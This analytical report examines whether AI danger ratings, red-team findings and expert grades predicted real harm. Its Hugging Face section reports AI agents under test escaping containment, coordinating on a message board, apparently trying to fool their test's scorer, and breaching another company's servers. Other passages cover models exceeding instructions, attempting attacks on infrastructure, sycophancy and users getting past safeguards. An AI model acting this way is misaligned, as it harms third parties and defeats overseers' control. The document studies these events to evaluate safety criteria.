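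Even a score of 93% is hard to convert into a risk estimate. The experts estimated the effect of a model that can solve a particular puzzle and all the easier ones, but real models sometimes fail easier puzzles and solve harder ones. A model that fails three of the 40 puzzles might fail the three hardest or three of medium difficulty, and the estimates differ between those cases.

Saturation makes one old disagreement easier to settle. A model that could solve nearly all of Cybench was hypothetical in March 2025 but existed a year later, so the workshop's two groups were in effect making different claims about a real system. Group A's average implies that criminals with such a model would succeed at the malware step 72% of the time, or in about 22 of 30 independent attempts. Group B's average implies 38%, or about 11 of 30. A trial of 30 attempts would favor the wrong group less than 5% of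 the time, provided that the participants were about as skilled as the criminals in the scenario and that the network they attacked was as messy as a real company's.

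## Cyber thresholds and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has checked the estimates built on Cybench against recorded losses from cybercrime. OpenAI's cyber ratings allow a cruder comparison, because both the ratings and several intrusions involving AI models have known dates.

| Date | Ratings and test results | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign that used its Claude models |
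| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | |
| April and May 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes results from simulated network attacks | OpenAI agents in training get round a block on internet access |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical | |
| 11–13 July 2026 | | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face |
| 30 July 2026 | | Anthropic discloses that its models breached outside organisations during tests |
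| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | |

A rating counts as a successful warning only if it covers the model that did the damage and how the damage happened. The harm appears to follow a rise in ratings, but that sequence alone doesn't meet this standard.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High

In November 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" and began planning as though each new model could. It described High as including models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which an outsider could easily mistake for the framework's definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reported that the next model in the series also fell short of High.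 GPT-5.3-Codex received the first High cybersecurity rating on 5 February 2026, so the forecast was right, although "near future" is a loose deadline and OpenAI assigned the rating itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied earlier cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI picked a test for each skill.

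| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete operations | 15 simulated network scenarios | 8 passed | 12 passed |

OpenAI derived its danger criterion from past harm, which is unusual for a developer and a better starting point than intuition. But it describes looking only at incidents that ended badly. To find out whether the three skills predict severe harm, it would also need to look at attackers who had all three and did little damage. OpenAI calls success on the tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

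OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High threshold because it wasn't consistent enough. The consistency test used 34 tasks with three attempts at each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Unless OpenAI had other evidence of consistency, very little separated the last model below the threshold from the first one above it.

In outside testing, the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than its predecessor on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) and about the same in two other categories. The model solved none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

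OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and was applying the rating as a precaution. Sam Altman, its chief executive, left out that qualification when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). A company that gives a rating whenever it can't rule a level out will tend to give it early, so some of the five months between the first High rating and the attack on Hugging Face may reflect OpenAI's caution more than its foresight.

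### Rising ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides a check from outside OpenAI. In one of its simulations, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. On expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, again with wide margins of error.

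AISI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and somebody had directed it to. The simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. Neither model completed a second simulation with stronger defences.

OpenAI's own results show a much larger jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. In July, Sol couldn't produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of the well-defended programs OpenAI tried. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. Astra also got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on that test too.

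The framework's first Critical condition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and the two successes that OpenAI describes in detail involve one browser and one operating system. Deciding how many were enough was again a matter of judgement. Still, the model OpenAI rated High and the one it rated Critical do differ in ability.

By July, however, the High rating no longer distinguished OpenAI's models from one another, because OpenAI had given it to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Thinking and all three versions of GPT-5.6. When nearly every new model has the same rating, finding it on a model involved in an incident provides almost no information.

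### A campaign before the first High rating

The earliest intrusion on the timeline fits the human misuse that OpenAI had in mind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. Anthropic's safety policy had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so there was no rating to check against the incident.

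OpenAI's High threshold describes this route fairly well, since it covers models that automate whole operations. But the campaign took place months before OpenAI rated any model High. The organisations the group got into may not have been "reasonably hardened", or human attackers may already have been able to get substantial help from models below the threshold. The campaign used Claude rather than an OpenAI model, so it is only indirect evidence about where OpenAI set its threshold. A few successful intrusions also fall far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm.

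### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

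The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

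Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

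According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of other private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

An internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and never intended to release it. OpenAI's summary of the incident doesn't include a cyber rating for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data, but Hugging Face's systems blocked their attempts to gain wider access.

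OpenAI published Sol's rating, High but not Critical, on 9 July, two days before the first break-in. It had found that Sol could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish. The technical report later concluded that agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments". The two findings are compatible because another model did most of the damage and hundreds of agents pooled their work, which METR says let them reach milestones that none could have reached alone. Sol's limited role doesn't show that its rating was too low.

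It is less clear whether the research model reached the Critical threshold. The agents set out to pass a test and ended up inside another company's production systems. That comes close to the framework's second Critical condition, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets given a high-level goal. Yet OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical. Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target in the framework's sense, or what agents achieve together may not count under the framework. The research model may also have met the condition without anyone classifying it.

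### A threat model built around attackers

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities in terms that could apply to a model acting on its own, but OpenAI assumes a human attacker in its threat model and safeguards. The February system card begins its threat model with profiles of "threat actors", and its safeguards include refusing harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users. These safeguards do little when the only user is the developer, who has asked the model to practise hacking.

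The attack also happened during internal testing, a stage at which the framework required safeguards only for Critical models. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections for ExploitGym to measure the models' full ability.

The risk models of Murray and colleagues would also have missed the July incident. They start from the number of criminals and the number of attempts, and no criminals were involved in July, so the estimated risk would have been zero. A model of this kind of incident would have to start from the number of test runs, then estimate how often an agent leaves its assigned task and how often it gets through the containment. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the probability of at least one breakout would be about 86%. An agent that found a way out could also share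 it with the others.

OpenAI had evidence of models exceeding their instructions, but kept it separate from the cyber rating. In two of the simulated networks from February, GPT-5.3-Codex came across secrets exposed by OpenAI's testing software and used them in its attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw and discussed the episode as a sign of skill. According to July's system card, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it also acknowledged that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

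The most specific warnings came from incidents inside OpenAI. In late May a team there noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decided it didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI patched the known weaknesses and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but the agents found new ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

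These events resembled the later attack far more closely than any benchmark score did, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Judging how well such alerts predict an attack would require knowing how many other alerts OpenAI received that were not followed by one.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, which makes it harder to attribute such harm to one unusual OpenAI model. This harm also came from testing, and a criterion about helping malicious users would not have described it.

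By September OpenAI had changed its account of how severe cyber harm could arise. It said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that the risk from the model applied during development as well as after release. It had also built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

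On this measure, the model with the higher danger rating behaved better. This is possible because the rating measures ability and the new test measures propensity, and training can raise one while lowering the other. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident and had trained Astra to respect this kind of restriction, so Astra's clean result is little evidence about other ways it might exceed its instructions. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, however, agents using a differently trained model from the same family regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

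### The missing comparison

Models' ability did rise between the ratings, which supports the view that OpenAI's criteria worked. There is stronger evidence that the criteria missed the danger, because they mostly left out the route to harm. That evidence comes from OpenAI's own documents and doesn't depend on counting incidents. The incidents are poor data for the statistical question of whether a High rating predicts harm.

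The value of a rating as a warning depends on the ratio

*P(High rating | harm) / P(High rating | no harm)*

Incident reports help estimate only the numerator of the ratio. The denominator requires a count of models and deployments that caused no harm, along with their ratings, and the developers' reports on these incidents don't include one. If almost every recent model is rated High, the ratio is close to 1 regardless of what happened at Hugging Face. The 700 agents count as one event for this purpose because they recruited one another.

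Safeguards also make the incident count harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating in ChatGPT as it did in the July tests, but OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An absence of incidents involving the public version would therefore provide little evidence about whether the rating was right. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, based on a test using an attack it had already studied in detail.

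Most of what outsiders know comes from the developers, and OpenAI wrote the fullest account of what went wrong at Hugging Face. METR's investigators had six days on site, looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

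Detection was partly luck. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, but could not at first identify the model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. A less watchful victim might never have reported anything. Since developers that monitor their models closely will find more incidents, the number a company discloses is a bad guide to how dangerous its models are.

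Neither of the July disclosures tests the prediction behind the High threshold, which is that models above it will help people carry out more damaging attacks. To test that, investigators would have to compare attacks involving models above the threshold with attacks involving models below it.

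## Expert testers' judgement of GPT-2, attack plans and GPT-4o

OpenAI's cyber ratings draw heavily on tests with a numerical score, but developers also use expert opinion as a criterion for danger. In *red-teaming*, experts act as attackers, look for ways to get something harmful out of a model, and report what worries them. In a related exercise, they grade what other people produce with the model's help, such as a written plan for an attack.

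A tester who gets a model to write a convincing phishing email has shown that the model can do this, and others can repeat the attempt. If the tester adds that criminals will now send more such emails, the demonstration is only weak evidence for that claim, which is a forecast of how other people will behave.

### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could produce a page or more of coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

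OpenAI described uses it could imagine but gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the warning. But withholding the model made sense only if misuse was reasonably likely. In May, OpenAI adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching each for misuse.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (a measure of model size) | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
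|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | — |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University got the credibility scores by surveying members of the public. Another OpenAI partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The testers therefore showed that the model could do some of what OpenAI feared.

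OpenAI released the largest version anyway, partly because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already available. That comparison is reasonable for a single decision, but each release becomes the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. The last two releases together raised the credibility score by 0.84 points.

OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment to find out whether anyone was misusing GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some users discussed misuse, mostly while GPT-2 was in the news, but showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code for doing so, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

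How much we can conclude from finding no misuse depends on who might have been misusing the model. Suppose the monitoring would have noticed 80% of misuse by amateurs but only 5% of misuse by governments. Finding nothing would then cut the odds of amateur misuse by 80%, and the odds of government misuse by only 5%. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but said that they could not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states.

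*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI's researchers had found fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. The professional threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups that might have gained from language models. The analysts said this was because nobody had convincingly shown the models to be much better than existing ways of producing text, and because it was still difficult to control what the models wrote.

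OpenAI did not really control access to GPT-2 during the delay, which weakens any argument that the delay prevented misuse by giving people time to prepare. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced plans to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind, but students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one. The full model was then public for months, and OpenAI found no one deploying it for misuse.

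The fear of GPT-2 itself therefore looks exaggerated, at least for misuse by amateurs in the first year or so. The testers were right that the model could write propaganda. They had much less evidence about whether propagandists would find it worth using, given that it took a few tries to get a good sample and people could already write such text themselves. Misuse of a later, more reliable model would not show that the decision about GPT-2 was right, although Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could eventually make such tools usable by unskilled people.

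### Grading plans for biological attacks

Testers of GPT-2 judged the model's own writing, but in trials of biological risk, experts grade and compare the work of people who have and have not used a model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran one of the first such comparisons at RAND, using two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

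The researchers formed 12 teams of three, generally including a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult, in one of four scenarios, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write an attack plan. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet and the other two could also use a language model.

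Four biologists and four security specialists graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), the biologists for biological feasibility and the others for operational feasibility. They used a form of the Delphi method. After grading alone, they met for two days, and for each plan the person with the lowest score explained it first, followed by the person with the highest. Everyone then gave a final score. Mouton and colleagues combined the two averages into a viability score:

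*viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)*

This formula gives lopsided plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gives a viability of 2.37 rather than 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
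| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Across both models, teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower than teams without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). With only 12 plans, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of AI, calculated from the scores in the table, runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The graders did not rate any plan as satisfactory.

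A single team could also shift the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent its first page disputing the premise of the exercise and received the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with AI would have scored 0.57 points below the internet-only teams instead of 0.22. The models' safeguards also affected the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet, and the trial partly measured those refusals.

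Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not, at the time, help plan a biological attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a broader claim from RAND's publications that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. He says this may be an overstatement, since the study tested only the writing of plans.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with narrower tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and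 usually finished within about three hours.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote detailed marking schemes for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each scored from 1 to 10. An expert who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers. With GPT-4, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 higher for students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, though this may be partly because language models write more detail than people do.

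The trial doesn't show whether GPT-4 helped experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. Any difference in how much GPT-4 helped them could therefore come from expertise, the removal of refusals, or both.

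OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depends on the stricter standard it used for each comparison. It used that standard because someone who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With ten comparisons, for example, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. In a footnote, OpenAI says that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only comparison. The company also points out that such corrections guard against false alarms, but in a test for danger, missing a threat may be much worse than a false alarm.

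A more recent trial, reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, found a clear effect. In it, 33 biologists with PhD-level training worked on virology and on protocols for catastrophic scenarios. Those with AI had an average fractional score of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully viable. The tasks and scales differ from those in the earlier trials, so the three sets of results can't be used to measure how much models improved.

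### What a grade says about an attack

An average grade is hard to convert into a chance of success, because one serious mistake can ruin a plan. If a plan has ten essential steps and its author gets each one right with a probability equal to the average score, about one plan in 21,000 would have every step right at a score of 0.37, and about one in 87 at 0.64. A 73% rise in the average grade would make such plans 240 times as common. These aren't estimates for Anthropic's trial, because real mistakes tend to cluster in the work of weaker planners and attackers can correct some of them. But a modest change in a grade could still correspond to a very large change in the number of workable plans, or to almost no change if every plan still contains a fatal error.

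OpenAI tried to deal with this by counting people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences weren't statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know how much additional access to information would be dangerous. On its own scale, only a 10 means that a step was completed successfully, so choosing 8 was a judgement about how close to success is dangerous.

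The problem with RAND's scale is that its descriptions of scores 6, 7 and 8 overlap. The description of a 6 mentions "only minor flaws" and "minimal adjustment", a 7 has no significant flaws but needs "moderate adaptation", and an 8 lacks major flaws. A plan with a few minor flaws could fit all three, even though the line between "problematic" and "satisfactory" falls between 6 and 7.

Nobody appears to have checked any of these grades against a real attempt, and there have been few attempts to check them against. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years were biological (about 0.017%, not the 0.0001% they print). Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, knew of no study that connected better access to information with the later steps towards an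 attack. The 2025 hands-on trial has since tested some of the laboratory work, but not whether people with better written plans did better in the laboratory.

Researchers could still partly test the graders by rewriting the records of past attempts as plans, removing identifying details and mixing them with the new plans. If graders gave high marks to a disguised version of the failed botulinum attack by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, there would be reason to doubt their other marks. There would be few cases, and experts might recognise the famous ones.

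### Testers who felt that GPT-4o was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update because it was too *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update came to be released.

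OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions. Its staff had also talked to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". The automated results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

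OpenAI considered holding back the update because of what the testers said, but it gave more weight to users' reactions and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied partly on those ratings. OpenAI believes the training helped make the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The model was therefore likely to do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for people. The testers' unease was not based on the ratings, so it could reveal a fault that they missed.

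Still, the testers didn't predict what happened. None explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their comments were easy to read as an early sign of the problem after the withdrawal. The outcome in this case is also OpenAI's own judgement that the behaviour was unacceptable. In its account, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed or establish whether it harmed anyone.

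We would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, observes that odd-seeming models are common during development and that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them. It adds that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty, given that they feel uneasy, is

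*(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%*

If testers feel uneasy about only 5% of sound updates, the figure is 61%. OpenAI's account covers one faulty update and doesn't include the numbers needed to choose between these cases. Even 21% might justify a week's delay, since waiting would do little harm and the company had to withdraw the update anyway.

OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even on qualitative judgement alone if necessary. This should reduce harm from faults that testers notice, but it will make the testers harder to evaluate, because nobody learns how a blocked update would have affected users.

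### Finding a fault and counting how often it occurs

The group of testers best at finding a fault may be poor at measuring how much difference a model makes. Mouton and colleagues recommend a diverse range of red-teamers because attackers are diverse. If each of 20 testers has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. As with averaged forecasts, extra people help much less if they share blind spots.

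But in their own trial, Mouton and colleagues found that differences between teams probably mattered far more than access to AI, and they suggest standardising the teams' skills in future. They had added three teams to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third specialised in getting past models' safeguards and had no background in biology or operations, but scored 5.24, the highest mark in the study. The chat logs and interviews suggested that this team did well because it read the scientific literature carefully, and that its speciality had little to do with its success.

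That top mark also needs correcting, because the team finished late and only four experts graded its plan, without meeting to discuss it. For the other plans, scores fell by an average of more than half a point after the discussion. Subtracting half a point would put the team at about 4.7, below the 5.11 of the best plan that went through the full process. The drop is more than twice the measured difference between teams with and without AI, so the grading procedure apparently affected the scores more than the models did. Without a real outcome to compare the scores with, it is impossible to tell whether the graders were more accurate before or after the discussion.

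Neither trial's final grades are a good measure of how far experts agreed independently. RAND's graders had heard each other's arguments. In OpenAI's trial, a second expert confirmed the first one's marks, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they differed. Even if agreement were high, the grades could still be wrong about attacks. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of the early trials they reviewed, including RAND's, OpenAI's and one by Anthropic, so the similar conclusions of those trials are not fully independent either.

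People using a model can misjudge how much it helps them, as METR found with software developers. In RAND's first scenario, the team with model B said it had been getting the information it needed, but its plan scored the lowest of the 12 main teams' plans.

When a fault shows up in ordinary use, developers can ask testers what seems wrong and then count how often it occurs. When testers said that GPT-4o felt off, OpenAI could have asked them to describe the problem, then had other people check random conversations from the A/B test for flattery without knowing which version produced them. If the share of flattering conversations had risen from 5% to 10%, OpenAI would have had about a nine in ten chance of detecting the increase with a sample of 600 from each version. No comparable sample exists for biological attacks, so developers have to rely on the graders' estimates of what would happen.

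## Expert warnings about AI in the 2024 elections

OpenAI worried in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to write propaganda. By late 2023, image and voice generators were widely available too, and many experts expected AI-made falsehoods to damage the 2024 elections. Elections have fixed dates, so these warnings, unlike most warnings about AI, specified when the harm would occur.

The best-known warning came from the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders. Its *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, ranked "misinformation and disinformation" first among 34 global risks for the following two years, ahead of extreme weather and war.

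### What the Forum asked

The Forum based the ranking on a survey of its own network between 4 September and 9 October 2023, and kept 1,490 responses. About 48% came from the private sector, 19% from academia and 12% from government. The respondents, whom the Forum calls experts, were a general panel on global risks rather than specialists in elections or AI.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Appendix B* (2024), 1,312 people rated the "likely impact (severity)" of at least one risk on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum took a simple average of the ratings for each risk. Misinformation averaged 4.7, while war between states came fifth with 4.2. 16% of respondents gave misinformation the top score of 7, but 24% gave it 3 or less. The Forum's definition of misinformation covered all false information, whether or not AI produced it.

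A separate question did mention AI. Respondents chose up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause "a material crisis on a global scale in 2024", and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, second only to extreme weather at 66%.

The report linked the top-ranked risk to elections in which close to three billion people would vote over two years. It warned that false information could seriously damage the legitimacy of new governments and lead to unrest, violence and terrorism. Most of these statements use "may" or "could". The Forum also asked over 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries. Misinformation ranked first in India, sixth in the United States and 11th in Britain.

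Others used stronger language. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, comparing deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. In August 2024, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the US election, but that nobody knew by how much. This forecast could hardly be wrong if a single changed vote counts as an impact.

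### Why nobody can score a 4.7

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance gets a Brier score once the outcome is known. A severity rating of 4.7 out of 7 can't be scored this way because it doesn't correspond to any event. The Forum didn't say how much damage a 4 or a 5 stood for, so two people who expected the same damage could give different ratings.

"Likely impact" also combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose one respondent sees a 10% chance of 100 units of damage, and another is certain of 10 units. Both expect 10 units on average, so they might give the same rating. If no damage occurs, the second respondent was wrong, but the first had given that outcome a 90% chance. Readers can't tell from the published average which respondent the panel resembled.

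Another problem is that ranks are relative. A risk can come first because people have become less worried about the others, and the Forum notes that severity scores were generally lower than the year before. The 53% is also relative, because it is the share of respondents who put AI misinformation in their top five. Someone who gave it a 3% chance could have chosen it if most of the other risks seemed even less likely.

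Observers could still compare the ranking with events if they agreed on a measure of damage. Ranking misinformation above war would be hard to defend if the measure were deaths, since conflicts killed more than 200,000 people in 2022, according to the same report. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier survey had overlooked armed conflict as a leading two-year risk. But misinformation can also contribute to wars and riots, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of the damage to attribute to it.

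### Counting the fakes

Because the warnings didn't specify an outcome, researchers had to choose one afterwards. Most of them counted examples.

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, collected publicly reported cases of AI-enabled election interference throughout 2024. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that CETaS had found such interference in 19 (17%) of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the final share could rise but not fall.

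CETaS then monitored the British, French and European Parliament elections in June and July. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in its main count, which covered the British campaign. CETaS found far higher but "still relatively moderate" volumes in the US presidential election, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

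In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive, and for the deceptive ones estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

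Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Many of these were ordinary campaigning, and in one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that photo editors or voice actors could have made each deceptive item for no more than a few hundred dollars.

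They also cite counts of "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by mislabelling real footage. In the US election, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many of these as AI-generated items. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one.

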